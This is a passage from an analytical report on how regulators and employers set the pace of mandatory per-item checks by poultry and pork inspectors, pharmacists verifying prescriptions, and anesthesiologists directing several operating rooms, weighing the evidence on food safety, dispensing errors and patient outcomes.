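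The first ruling required FSIS to have a person look at every bird, and the second let it give that person far more birds, but neither set a minimum time per carcass. Together they came close to reading the statute as requiring only that inspectors be present. AFGE's *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now* stresses the court's warning that the decision might not predict how judges would treat permanent regulations. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* records that when FSIS made the model permanent for poultry in 2014, the union challenged it again, this time with a poultry inspector named Charles Painter. The system remains in force.

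### How 175 birds a minute spread by waiver

FSIS first proposed a limit of 175 birds per minute for the new poultry system, because pilot plants had run at up to that speed. After public comments it settled on 140, saying it needed to see how other plants coped. The 20 chicken plants from the pilot got waivers to continue at 175.

In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, asked FSIS to let plants run at any speed at which they could keep their process under control. FSIS refused the petition in January 2018, explaining that it already had a waiver procedure. In the same letter, it said it would consider waivers for more plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute. Applicants needed a year under the new system, a Salmonella record at or better than the national standard, no recent enforcement action, and evidence that their equipment or methods would keep food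 at least as safe at the higher speed. Once approved, they had to test for Salmonella weekly and for general bacterial counts daily, and share the results.

FSIS stopped taking waiver applications in March 2020. By 2024, 44 plants had waivers and slaughtered 33 percent of the country's young chickens. The new system as a whole covered 94 percent. The regulation permits waivers for limited periods, to allow experiments with new procedures. Some of the original pilot plants have now had waivers for more than 25 years.

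The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union for meatpacking workers, challenged the waivers in court in July 2020, arguing that FSIS had ignored the danger to plant employees. FSIS asked the court to send the matter back to it, then changed the waivers so that plants also had to supply data on worker safety. The suit ended in April 2023 without a ruling on whether the faster lines were lawful.

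### The cap on pork lines

FSIS took a similar approach to pork, but wanted no numerical limit on line speed. The ordinary maximum for market hogs is 1,106 an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. In October 2019 FSIS created the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System, which moved sorting and trimming to company employees, reduced the number of government inspectors, and let each plant choose its own speed as long as it controlled contamination.

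The UFCW sued over both the line speeds and the loss of inspectors. On March 31, 2021, a federal court in Minnesota struck down only the speed provision, and the cap returned at the end of June. The court found the decision arbitrary because FSIS had invited comments on worker safety and then declined to consider them. The ruling did not depend on whether inspectors could keep up. The rest of the rule survived, including the smaller number of inspectors.

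A few months later FSIS announced a trial that would allow faster lines again in exchange for data. Six plants joined in 2022, with limits from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. At the highest limit, a hog passes every 2.5 seconds. The six plants slaughtered about 19 percent of US market hogs in 2024, so in pork, as in poultry, a trial covers a substantial part of the industry.

### The proposals of 2026

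In January 2025 FSIS published two studies of worker safety in plants with faster lines. On March 17 the Agriculture Department announced it would extend the waivers and start work on new rules. It also stopped requiring poultry plants to send in worker-safety data. The proposed rules appeared in the Federal Register on February 19, 2026, with comments due by April 20.

The poultry proposal would let any young chicken plant in the new system run at 175 birds a minute, and raise the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) would remove the pork cap again. Both would stop requiring plants to confirm each year that they have a programme to monitor working conditions. In a press release issued two days before publication, USDA (2026) presents the changes as a way to lower food costs. In its central estimate for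 chicken, FSIS expects 58 more plants to speed up, with net benefits of $184 million a year.

FSIS also asks whether it should abolish the poultry limit altogether rather than stop at 175. It points to the European Union, where it says only the Netherlands sets a fixed national limit and the other countries judge each plant on hygiene, animal welfare and proper inspection.

The proposal would also drop the conditions attached to the waivers. A chicken plant could run at 175 birds a minute without a year's experience, a good Salmonella record or the extra testing. It would first have to revise its safety plan, and would still have to sample for bacteria at the ordinary minimum rate. FSIS considers the old conditions unnecessary because it is now satisfied that plants can handle the speed, and because the inspector in charge can slow a line when problems arise.

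The power to slow the line would be the main check on an individual plant. The proposed wording lets the inspector in charge use it on three grounds: the plant has lost control of its process, the way the birds are presented prevents adequate inspection of each carcass in the time available, or the health of the flock does. An inspector who simply finds a third of a second too short, when the birds are healthy and the line is in order, does not clearly have grounds to act. Slowing the line also costs the plant money, so the inspector has to defend a judgement call against people with a strong interest in disputing it.

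Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) reported on May 29 that the proposals were still in rulemaking and that unions were ready to sue if the department made them final. A suit would probably revisit the argument from Minnesota. FSIS now argues that it has no authority over plant workers' safety and so no duty to consider it, relying on *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about environmental reviews.

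### What the food-safety data can and cannot support

FSIS bases its case for faster lines on the HIMP pilot, a risk assessment, and records from plants with waivers. This evidence comes from real plants, which is an advantage over laboratory studies of inspection, but none of it comes from an experiment that randomly assigned line speeds.

Plants volunteered for the pilot, and FSIS compared each plant's performance under the new model with its earlier performance under traditional inspection. The baseline figures on defects in GAO's *Meat and Poultry Pilot Inspection Project* come from 16 of the chicken plants in the pilot. Plants that volunteer may be better run than most, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from that of other changes in those years, such as the 1996 rule, which made every plant do more to prevent contamination.

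For hogs, FSIS compared its five pilot plants with 21 others and found that the pilot plants complied better with sanitation rules, had fewer defects unrelated to safety, and did at least as well on Salmonella. They also received more checks from inspectors away from the line, as intended. But the comparison is a weak test of speed, because the pilot plants averaged an estimated 1,099 hogs an hour in 2013, only 12 percent more than the 977 averaged by the others. The pilot average was also slightly below the 1,106 cap that FSIS later used these results to abolish, although at least one plant reached about 1,295.

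FSIS's 2019 risk assessment for pork concluded that moving inspectors to work away from the line was unlikely to leave more carcasses with Salmonella. It dealt more with how inspectors spend their time than with how fast a line can run. A 2013 audit by the department's own Inspector General had already concluded that FSIS had not overseen the pilot, HIMP, adequately and might have increased the risks to food safety. This matters because having fewer inspectors on the line makes sense only if FSIS supervises the plants closely in other ways.

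The best evidence on chicken is an FSIS-commissioned study by L.A. Cox Jr. in *Poultry Science* (2021). It covered 97 plants in the new system between July 2018 and July 2019, and used several statistical methods to compare plants with and without line-speed waivers. Neither Salmonella nor noncompliance records, which inspectors write when a plant breaks a rule, were significantly more common at the faster plants.

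This result is evidence against the simplest prediction, that a faster line must mean dirtier chicken. But plants needed a good Salmonella record to get a new waiver, so even if speed does some harm, these unusually clean plants could still look average. Several of the plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study is weaker evidence about 175 than its place in the proposal suggests.

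FSIS itself has said that faster lines are "predicted to result in higher" Salmonella prevalence unless something compensates. The Safe Food Coalition (2026), an alliance of consumer groups that opposes the pork proposal, quotes this earlier statement. The two findings are compatible, because plants that added equipment, staff or antimicrobial treatment may have cancelled out the effect of speed. The waiver conditions put pressure on them to show that they had, and a plant that speeds up under the proposed rule would face less pressure to do so. FSIS fairly answers that the waiver plants are large, like the plants most likely to speed up next, but similar size does not show that their safety records are similar.

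For pork, FSIS compared noncompliance rates at the six trial plants with those at similar large plants under traditional inspection. Over 14 months before the cap returned and during the trial itself, up to February 2025, the trial plants' rates were similar or lower. The coalition objects that FSIS lacks industry-wide data on pathogens in pork, and so cannot tell whether any type of plant has reduced contamination or whether the new rule makes it worse. The evidence is most limited for turkey, where one plant has a waiver to run at 60 birds a minute. FSIS admits that the data are limited but would extend that speed to all 22 turkey plants in the new system.

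Noncompliance records are also poor evidence that inspection still works as each inspector oversees more. Inspectors write the records, so a low number can mean that a plant is clean or that inspectors saw less. Staff who work away from the line make many of the relevant checks, and line speed does not directly limit them, but the number could still fall if inspection got worse.

Salmonella tests avoid that problem, but they measure bacteria, which the inspector at the end of the line cannot see. They can show that a plant controls bacteria at 175 birds a minute, but not whether a person looking at that many birds finds the tumours and smears of faeces. The lower defect rates at the pilot hog plants are more relevant, but they reflect the combined work of company sorters and government inspectors. To learn what the final inspection adds, FSIS would have to count, at several line speeds, how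 many defective birds reach the inspector and how many get past.

There is reasonable evidence that selected, closely monitored plants can run faster without more Salmonella. There is much less evidence for FSIS's statement that one inspector can effectively inspect each bird at that pace. If the critics of visual inspection are right, whether the inspector can do so may matter little for public health. But the statute still requires someone to inspect every bird, so in that case the honest course would be to ask Congress to change the duty.

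### Injuries to workers

The risks to workers who cut and hang birds differ from the risks to consumers who eat the meat, so a line could be safe for one group but not the other. The two studies from January 2025 deal only with workers. In the poultry plants, 40 percent of workers reported work-related pain, but pain was no more common where the line ran faster. The pork study enrolled 574 workers at the six trial plants. Faster lines raised the risk of muscle and joint disorders at one plant and had no effect or lowered it at the other five.

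In both studies, risk was more closely tied to the number of pieces each worker handled per minute than to the speed of the line. Plants could keep that number down by adding workers. Critics told Bloomberg Government that the plants in the research were fully staffed and that most plants are not. The UFCW sees the same studies as proof that faster lines increase the danger, according to WLJ, a livestock newspaper. The disagreement is largely about whether plants will hire enough workers when they speed up.

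A plant that raises its line speed from 140 to 175 birds a minute can keep each cutter's workload the same by hiring a quarter more cutters. But the new system still puts one inspector before the chiller, so the inspector's workload rises with the line speed.

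## Pharmacists who verify prescriptions

A pharmacist normally has to check every prescription medicine before the pharmacy hands it over. Poultry inspection also covers every item, but a poultry inspector works for the government, while a pharmacist usually works for the company that profits from filling the prescription. A pharmacy chain decides how many pharmacists to employ and how many prescriptions to expect from each, and it can pay bonuses for speed.

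Pharmacists routinely serve as the last check before a drug reaches a patient, as *An analysis of pharmacists' workplace patient safety perceptions* notes. They compare the bottle with the prescription to confirm that it holds the right drug at the right strength and that the label has the right patient and directions. Barcode scanners can do some of this. But pharmacists also have to judge whether the dose makes sense for the patient and whether the drug is dangerous alongside others the patient takes.

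The pharmacist's judgement matters because most medication errors start with the prescriber. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* attributes 70 percent of medication errors to prescribing and 4 percent to dispensing errors, in which the patient gets something other than what the doctor ordered. A hurried pharmacist who only compares the bottle with the prescription will miss any mistake in the prescription.

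US law also requires pharmacists to refuse a prescription for an opioid or other controlled drug if it has no legitimate medical purpose. The pharmacist and the doctor share responsibility for ensuring that it has one. The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), filed against the CVS pharmacy chain, lists warning signs, or "red flags", such as a patient asking for an early refill, collecting similar drugs from several doctors, or paying cash despite having insurance. The pharmacist must resolve any red flags before dispensing, perhaps by checking a state database of controlled-drug prescriptions or phoning the doctor, and must record the outcome. A doctor's office may not answer at night or at weekends, so one doubtful prescription can take far longer than an ordinary one.

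### How many prescriptions one pharmacist checks

Pharmacy law generally doesn't limit how fast pharmacists verify prescriptions. Many US states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise, but not how many prescriptions they produce together. In a disciplinary case published by the Alberta College of Pharmacy, a Canadian regulator, the tribunal acknowledged that neither legislation nor professional standards capped the number of prescriptions. It still ruled that dispensing more than 800 a day was unreasonable for a pharmacist with one assistant, and the regulator suspended the pharmacy's licence in 2018. A regulator can therefore punish an extreme volume without a cap, but the ruling doesn't establish whether a lower volume, such as 400 a day, is too high.

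Ordinary volumes are much lower. CVS fills more than a billion prescriptions a year at over 9,000 pharmacies, or about 300 a day at each. The company says it employs more than 27,000 pharmacists, according to Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026), which comes to about 37,000 prescriptions a year for each. Jim Aichelman, a California pharmacist who works outside the chains, told the trade magazine Drug Topics that he processed 200 to 250 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift with three or four technicians. Hospital pharmacists verify doctors' medication orders, and Drug Topics describes a study at a Houston medical centre in which some verified more than 400 in a shift.

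The table assumes a 2,000-hour working year at CVS and eight-hour days in Houston and Alberta.

| | Volume per pharmacist | Per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS average | about 37,000 a year | 19 | 3.2 minutes |
| Aichelman's pharmacy | 200 to 250 a shift | 25 to 31 | 1.9 to 2.4 minutes |
| Busiest Houston shifts | over 400 a shift | over 50 | under 72 seconds |
| Alberta disciplinary case | over 800 a day | over 100 | under 36 seconds |

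These times are upper limits because they assume the pharmacist does nothing else. Community pharmacists also give vaccinations, advise patients and answer the phone. Hospital orders differ from retail prescriptions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

In an anonymous online discussion, *New Pharmacist Laws regarding scripts count and max hours*, one participant claims to verify up to 75 prescriptions an hour safely, or one every 48 seconds, under conditions that include a phone that never rings, no questions from staff, no patients to advise and no calls to or from doctors. This is weak evidence, but the conditions matter because they rule out calling the doctor, which is one of the main ways to resolve a red flag. Another participant objects that a limit of ten prescriptions an hour would destroy their outpatient pharmacy.

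Mail-order pharmacies, and central-fill pharmacies that prepare medicines for other pharmacies to hand out, can reduce interruptions by dividing the work. One pharmacist can review the prescription and the patient's record while another compares the finished bottle with the label. If the second pharmacist checks 300 bottles an hour, each bottle gets 12 seconds. That may be enough to match tablets with a picture on a screen, but not to consider the patient's other medicines, so the safety of the whole process depends on how long the first pharmacist had. Total pharmacist time per prescription is therefore a much more useful measure in these pharmacies than the speed of the last step.

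### Do busier pharmacists make more errors?

The Houston study (Gorbach et al., 2015) is one of the few to compare errors with the number of orders each pharmacist verified. It covered 1.9 million orders, 50 pharmacists and 92 reported errors in the year to June 2012. According to Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely*, the error rate per 100 shifts was 2.58 when a pharmacist verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400.

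Errors per shift would rise with volume even if the risk per order stayed the same. If the first two groups averaged 150 and 300 orders, volume doubled while errors more than tripled, so the risk per order rose by about 60 percent. Between the second and third groups, errors rose by about a third, probably no more than orders did. The study is therefore some evidence that checks get worse on busier shifts, but not that they keep getting worse at the highest volumes.

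The absolute rates call for caution. The overall rate was 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, but the quietest of the three groups, with at most 200 orders per shift, had 2.58 errors per 100 shifts, or at least 12.9 per 100,000 orders. These figures are consistent only if lighter shifts with almost no errors accounted for most of the orders, or if the researchers calculated the two rates on different bases.

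Nobody assigned these workloads at random. Error rates were highest on evening shifts and higher on weekdays than at weekends, and those shifts may differ in their patients, drugs and staffing as well as in volume. The comparison could instead understate the harm from a heavy workload if managers give the heaviest shifts to their best pharmacists.

The bigger difficulty is that many errors go unreported. Swedish pharmacies must report errors by law, and in December 2007 they reported about 15 per 100,000 items dispensed, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*. In Trinidad, researchers looked for errors themselves without telling the pharmacists why they were there. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school* reports that they found errors in 2.1 percent of prescriptions, about 140 times the Swedish rate.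 The two countries' pharmacies differ, as do the definitions of an error, but real differences in safety seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Other searches for errors have found more. *An analysis of pharmacists' workplace patient safety perceptions* cites a study by Flynn and colleagues that found problems in over 20 percent of prescriptions. At one CVS store, Oklahoma investigators found 66 errors in 305 prescriptions, or nearly 22 percent, though the state was investigating conditions there, so the store was hardly typical. The Oklahoma rate is more than 4,000 times the Houston rate. A study that relies on reported errors can miss most errors, and a busy pharmacist has less time both to notice an error and to report it.

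In Trinidad, the error rate was lowest in the inpatient pharmacy, at 1.2 percent, and highest in the adult outpatient pharmacy, at 2.6 percent. The outpatient pharmacy served an average of 254 patients in eight hours with at most four pharmacists, and fewer at lunchtime, when the queue was longest. This fits the idea that workload causes errors, but outpatients and inpatients also take different medicines.

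Pharmacists tend to blame errors on workload. In a Nebraska survey, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of pharmacists recalled being involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and they attributed most of the problems to workloads that made them rush. They are well placed to know, but they also have reason to prefer that explanation to carelessness. Newer national data from Finland don't settle the question. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* (Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues, 2024) covers errors that pharmacies reported voluntarily, and a rise in such reports can mean either more errors or more honesty about them.

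A test with a known right answer avoids the reporting problem. In 2016 the Chicago Tribune tested how often pharmacies would dispense dangerous pairs of drugs without warning the patient. CVS stores did so 63 percent of the time, the worst result of any chain, according to the Justice Department. Pharmacists told the newspaper about assembly-line conditions and hundreds of prescriptions a day, but the failure rate alone doesn't show whether workload or carelessness caused the failures.

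### How CVS allegedly set the pace

The Justice Department's case against CVS describes in unusual detail how a company can set the time pharmacists have for a legally required check. CVS denied the allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

According to the department, CVS calculated staffing from "labor standards", which set how long each task should take. CVS timed selected pharmacists who were already meeting its performance targets, but did not check whether they did the tasks as the law required. If those pharmacists were fast because they skipped steps, the standards gave every pharmacist too little time to do the steps properly. The standards also allowed too little time for prescriptions with red flags.

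The department alleged that when CVS budgeted less for staff than these estimates called for, the company raised the number of prescriptions it expected staff to fill per hour. Stores that missed their targets lost staff hours, which made the next target harder to meet.

Pharmacists' bonuses at CVS depended partly on how many prescriptions they filled compared with the company's forecast. After 2012 CVS nominally left controlled drugs out of the count, so a pharmacist who spent an hour investigating a suspicious opioid prescription filled nothing that counted during that hour. CVS also graded stores on how much of their work they finished on time. A prescription that a customer wanted in fifteen minutes turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red once it had passed.

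At least one chain besides CVS has rewarded volume. In *Beyond Prescription Volume*, Mostafavi (2026) writes that at the busy chain pharmacy he used to manage, the number of prescriptions sold could determine the store's tier, which in turn affected the manager's bonus. He accepts that pharmacies need to measure volume, but argues that when this measure dominates, the rest of a pharmacist's work becomes invisible.

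The Justice Department also gave examples of oversight in name only. One CVS district leader admitted that pharmacists had no time to call doctors and ticked a box to confirm calls they had not made. A supervisor said most pharmacists were not checking the state database.

In 2019 CVS tried to make some of these checks compulsory. Its software required pharmacists to call the doctor before filling extremely high opioid doses or certain dangerous combinations. According to the department, the number of alerts was overwhelming, so CVS paused the system and brought it back without the requirement. Pharmacists then skipped the call in more than 80 percent of cases. Some of those calls may have been unnecessary, because a patient with advanced cancer, for example, can need a very high dose. It is hard to tell how many were unnecessary when the calls weren't made.

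CVS had also tested a checklist for high-risk opioids in 2018. It estimated that using the checklist throughout the chain would add $11 million in labour costs, or about one cent per prescription over a billion prescriptions, and decided against it.

Employees made hundreds of complaints about understaffing to the company's ethics line. Management reviewed the complaints that the department quoted and found that each store's staffing hours were in line with those of other stores. That comparison can identify a store that is worse staffed than the rest, but it can't detect a shortage that affects every store.

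### State boards and quotas

The state boards that license pharmacies have mostly dealt with understaffing one store at a time. Oklahoma fined CVS in 2020 over four pharmacies. In one case, CVS had failed to properly dispense a teenager's epilepsy medicine, which led to uncontrollable seizures. Virginia issued many citations between 2021 and 2023 because pharmacists had failed to verify prescriptions accurately. At one Virginia store, staff told inspectors they could barely take a bathroom break in a twelve-hour shift.

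In February 2024 Ohio's pharmacy board put a CVS store on indefinite probation and ordered it to schedule enough staff to keep fatigue and distraction from interfering with a pharmacist's judgement. The store could not base staffing on prescription volume alone. The order addresses the real problem, since two stores with the same volume can have very different amounts of other work, but a requirement for "enough" staff is harder to enforce than a specific number.

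Later that year CVS paid $1.25 million to resolve Ohio's claims of critical understaffing at 22 stores. Eight of the stores went on probation, and CVS committed another $250,000 to monitor them. The $1.25 million comes to about $57,000 a store, well under a year's pay for one full-time pharmacist. A company that compared only those two costs would find it cheaper to leave the job vacant, though it would also face probation and bad publicity.

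California bans chain pharmacies from setting quotas for their pharmacists. The ban stops chains from demanding a fixed number of prescriptions, but it doesn't guarantee pharmacists time to check each one. A chain can still cut staff, and the remaining pharmacists will feel pressure from the queue at the counter.

### The federal settlements

CVS first argued that the duty was unclear, complaining in 2024 that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (Durkin Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). The complaint has some merit, because a pharmacist who refuses too readily leaves people in pain without medicine they need. In April 2025 CVS asked the court to dismiss most of the claims. Its lawyers argued that the government had not shown that the doctors behind more than 9,500 prescriptions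 had written them unlawfully (Gavin, 2025).

In October 2026, CVS settled for $315 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under a separate agreement with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), it must monitor its pharmacies for illegal dispensing and evaluate doctors suspected of illegal prescribing. Better information of this kind could save pharmacists time, since, according to the department, a patient refused at one CVS store could previously go to another. But none of the reported terms sets a minimum time per prescription or a maximum number per pharmacist.

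Walgreens settled a similar case in April 2025. The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M* describes allegations that the chain had filled millions of invalid prescriptions. Walgreens owed at least $300 million, an amount based on its ability to pay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025), the company welcomed closing all its opioid litigation with governments on terms that favoured its cash flow. For seven years, Walgreens must require pharmacists to confirm that prescriptions for controlled drugs are valid and must train them every year, according to RISE Health's *Walgreens settles US opioid prescription allegations for $300M*. It must also verify that its pharmacies have enough staff to comply. This requirement addresses workload more directly than CVS's reported terms do, but it also sets no number.

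Walmart agreed in August 2026 to pay $50 million over similar allegations involving thousands of prescriptions, according to DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

Future cases may be harder for the government to win. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read two DEA regulations narrowly in a case brought by Neumann's Pharmacy. In *Fifth Circuit Adopts Narrow Interpretation of Two Critical DEA Regulations* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises companies accused of neglecting the duty to scrutinize prescriptions for controlled drugs to consider whether the ruling gives them new defences. If courts narrow that duty, the legally required check will take less time, and it will be harder to argue that a chain gives its pharmacists too little time for it.

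## Anesthesiologists who direct several operating rooms at once

Medicare limits anesthesiologists in US hospitals to four concurrent cases, whereas pharmacists generally have no legal limit on how many prescriptions they check. A nurse anesthetist or another qualified clinician stays with each patient throughout, while the anesthesiologist moves between rooms. According to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, this arrangement is the most common way to deliver anesthesia in the United States.

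The limit has stayed at four since the current rule took effect at the end of 1998. The rule also requires the anesthesiologist to take part in person at certain points in each operation, and these often coincide. A hospital can therefore stay within the limit and still be unable to provide the oversight Medicare pays for.

### What Medicare requires and what it pays

*Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City, PC* (Kays, 2015), a federal trial judge's order in a billing dispute, sets out the rules. The physician must do seven things for each patient: examine the patient beforehand; prescribe the anesthesia plan; personally take part in its most demanding aspects, including induction and emergence (putting the patient under and waking them up) where these apply; make sure a qualified person does everything else in the plan; monitor the patient at frequent intervals; stay physically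 present and available for emergencies; and provide whatever care the patient needs afterwards. The emergence requirement applies only to general anesthesia.

Medicare pays at one of four levels, depending on how far the anesthesiologist was involved.

| Level | When it applies | Who collects |
|---|---|---|
| Personally performed | The anesthesiologist does the whole case alone | The anesthesiologist, at the full fee |
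| Medical direction | Two to four cases overlap, and the anesthesiologist performs all seven duties in each | Half to the anesthesiologist, half to the nurse anesthetist or their employer |
| Medical supervision | More than four cases overlap, or the anesthesiologist misses a duty | The anesthesiologist, at a lower rate than for direction |
| Not medically directed | No anesthesiologist directs the nurse anesthetist | The nurse anesthetist |

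If operations of equal length each carry a full fee of $400, an anesthesiologist who does one alone earns $400. Directing two at once pays half the fee for each, which also comes to $400. Directing three pays $600 and directing four pays $800, all in the same stretch of time. A fifth overlapping case moves all five to the supervision rate, so it raises the anesthesiologist's income only if that rate is above $160 per case, or 40 percent of the full fee. The payment rule works as a cap because it rewards adding a third and a fourth room but largely removes the reward for adding more.

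A practice that employs both the anesthesiologist and the nurse anesthetists collects both halves of Medicare's payment. It therefore earns as much for a directed case as for one that an anesthesiologist handles alone, but needs far fewer anesthesiologists. Kays notes that one anesthesiologist directing four nurse anesthetists could earn the same revenue in a quarter of the time it would take an anesthesiologist to handle four cases in turn.

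Many hospitals apply Medicare's rules, including the cap, to all patients because they don't tell clinical staff how a patient is insured. They withhold this information to reduce the risk that some patients get worse care. Medicare's rules also restrict what else the anesthesiologist may do. Under a billing standard at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, a physician directing up to four cases ordinarily can't treat anyone else, but may deal with a short emergency nearby.

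### When every room starts at 7:30

An anesthesiologist can perform some of the seven duties for one patient at a time, such as examining four patients and settling their anesthesia plans before the first operation begins. But induction and emergence happen at a particular moment in each room, and an emergency can happen at any time.

Suppose each operation needs the anesthesiologist for a fifth of its length, at times unrelated to events in the other rooms. Three rooms then need 60 percent of the anesthesiologist's time on average, but two or more will need the anesthesiologist at once about 10 percent of the time. With four rooms, this rises to 18 percent.

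Real operations conflict more than that because hospitals tend to start the first cases of the day at the same time. If three patients under one anesthesiologist enter their rooms at 7:30 and each needs 22 minutes of attention, the second waits until 7:52 and the third until 8:14, unless a colleague steps in.

*Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) estimated how often a hospital would run out of anesthesiologists in this way. The study used a year of records, covering 15,656 cases, from 24 operating rooms at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia. For each minute, it counted the rooms with a patient at a stage that called for an anesthesiologist, and compared that count with the number of anesthesiologists who would be available at different ratios. It did not track where the anesthesiologists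 actually were.

Epstein and Dexter counted a day as having a "supervision lapse" if, for at least five minutes, more rooms needed an anesthesiologist than there were anesthesiologists. With 24 rooms, lapses occurred on 35 percent of days when each anesthesiologist supervised two rooms (twelve anesthesiologists) and on 99 percent when each supervised three (eight anesthesiologists). They did not test four rooms each, the most that Medicare allows, but lapses would be at least as common with only six anesthesiologists.

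Such results depend heavily on what counts as needing an anesthesiologist. Here, induction was counted from the moment the patient entered the operating room until three minutes after the breathing tube was in, while emergence was counted as only the three minutes after the tube came out. The count also included nerve blocks, turning a patient face down, and dangerous readings that persisted, such as blood oxygen below 90 percent for two minutes.

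Several assumptions may have made lapses look rarer than they are. Epstein and Dexter assumed that any free anesthesiologist could cover any room, as if all 24 belonged to one team. They also left out many events that an anesthesiologist would normally rush to. For example, they did not count blood pressure of 220/140 for 20 minutes in an operation scheduled for one hour.

Dangerous readings accounted for only about 15 percent of the minutes when an anesthesiologist was needed. Most of the rest came from routine steps, and the number of rooms needing an anesthesiologist almost always peaked by 8 a.m. A hospital can therefore prevent many clashes by staggering its first cases or bringing in extra anesthesiologists early. When each anesthesiologist covered three rooms, lapses occurred on 99 percent of days, but on only 14 percent when the period up to 8 a.m. was excluded. Nurse anesthetists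 need breaks, however, and counting the staff who relieve them raised the latter figure to 62 percent. At two rooms each, it was only 2 percent, even with breaks. A hospital that moves from two rooms to three may have to spend some of its savings on relief staff.

Epstein and Dexter set out to check an earlier French simulation, which had found the same peak at the start of the day. In that simulation, the risk of a lapse ranged from 14 to 87 percent when each anesthesiologist covered two rooms. The risk was higher with short operations and lower in large suites, where pooling helps as it does with remote vehicle operators. Having one unassigned anesthesiologist greatly reduced the risk.

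Pooling has a drawback in medicine that the count does not measure, since a colleague who steps in may not know the patient. Epstein and Dexter concede that this could worsen care in complicated cases. Research on handovers, in which one anesthesia clinician passes a patient to another during surgery, gives some support to that concern. The review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* pooled eight studies and found a 44 percent higher risk of death or complications in hospital after a handover. However, the studies' results varied widely, and long, difficult operations are more likely to involve a handover. Covering a single induction for a colleague is also a much smaller change than taking over a case.

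### Lapses or delays?

The study drew two letters of protest from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. Abouleish and Stead, writing for its practice management committee, argued that the researchers had found overlapping demands on anesthesiologists rather than lapses in supervision, because they never observed what anesthesiologists did. A case may wait until the anesthesiologist is free. The society's officers added that anesthesiologists stagger starts every day, even when the official schedule doesn't show it. They thought the study's definitions of when a physician must be present were far too broad, and they objected to using the same word for a short wait before induction and a patient in danger.

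The researchers largely accepted the point about waiting, and replied that administrators should expect delays if they asked each anesthesiologist to cover more rooms. The critics are right that the 35 and 99 percent figures don't measure how often anesthesiologists were missing. But the figures do show that, with three rooms per anesthesiologist, a hospital like this one can't simultaneously start every first case on time, have an anesthesiologist at every induction and manage without extra staff in the morning.

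When anesthesiologists can't both start cases on time and be present for each start, their choice probably depends on which failure people will notice. A late start annoys the surgeon and appears in the hospital's statistics. If the nurse anesthetist begins without the anesthesiologist and nothing goes wrong, few people will know. Several colleagues told Epstein and Dexter that they saw no need to be in the room when an experienced nurse anesthetist handled a straightforward case, as long as they were immediately available. The society's officers called this remark hearsay and said it did not reflect the American standard of care. The remark is weak evidence of what anesthesiologists do, but some evidently regard the required presence as optional.

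In a letter to the US health department on deregulation, AANA, the nurse anesthetists' professional association, cites the 35 percent figure as proof that anesthesiologists who collect half the fee on up to four cases consistently fail to meet Medicare's conditions. The study can't support that claim, for the reason Abouleish and Stead gave. AANA also has a stake in this, since its members could do more work on their own if physicians had a smaller role.

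### Do patients fare worse?

When two rooms need the anesthesiologist at once, the result might be only a few minutes' delay, so evidence about staffing has to be considered alongside evidence about patient outcomes. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Michael Burns, Sachin Kheterpal and colleagues analysed 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They concentrated on operations with a nurse anesthetist and little involvement by trainee doctors.

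Anesthesiologists sign in and out of each case electronically. The researchers used those times to calculate how many operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering, on average, during that patient's surgery. If the anesthesiologist covered four rooms for the first hour of a two-hour operation and two for the second, that patient's average was three. The researchers then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital. They counted how many patients died within 30 days or had a major complication of the heart, lungs, digestive system or urinary system, or a serious bleed or infection.

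| Average operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 0.19 points |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 0.69 points |

The anesthesiologist covered only one operation in a further 48,555 cases. Compared with the first row, the rate was 4 percent higher in the second row and 14 percent higher in the third. If the thinner coverage caused the whole difference, about one extra patient in 530 died or had a major complication when the anesthesiologist covered between two and three operations, and about one in 145 when the anesthesiologist covered more than three. These figures combine deaths with complications that patients may recover from, so they don't show how many extra people died.

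The increase from the first row to the second is small enough that a modest bias could explain it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.08, nearly includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result for the third row is firmer, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.21, and risk rose with each step in coverage, as it would if coverage affected risk.

However, nobody assigned patients to anesthesiologists at random, and matching can only account for what hospitals record. Anesthesiologists may cover the most rooms on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, when tired surgeons or too few ward nurses could also harm patients. Hospitals that routinely have one anesthesiologist cover four rooms may also have less experienced nurse anesthetists or take longer to send help. Any of these would make covering more rooms look more harmful than it is.

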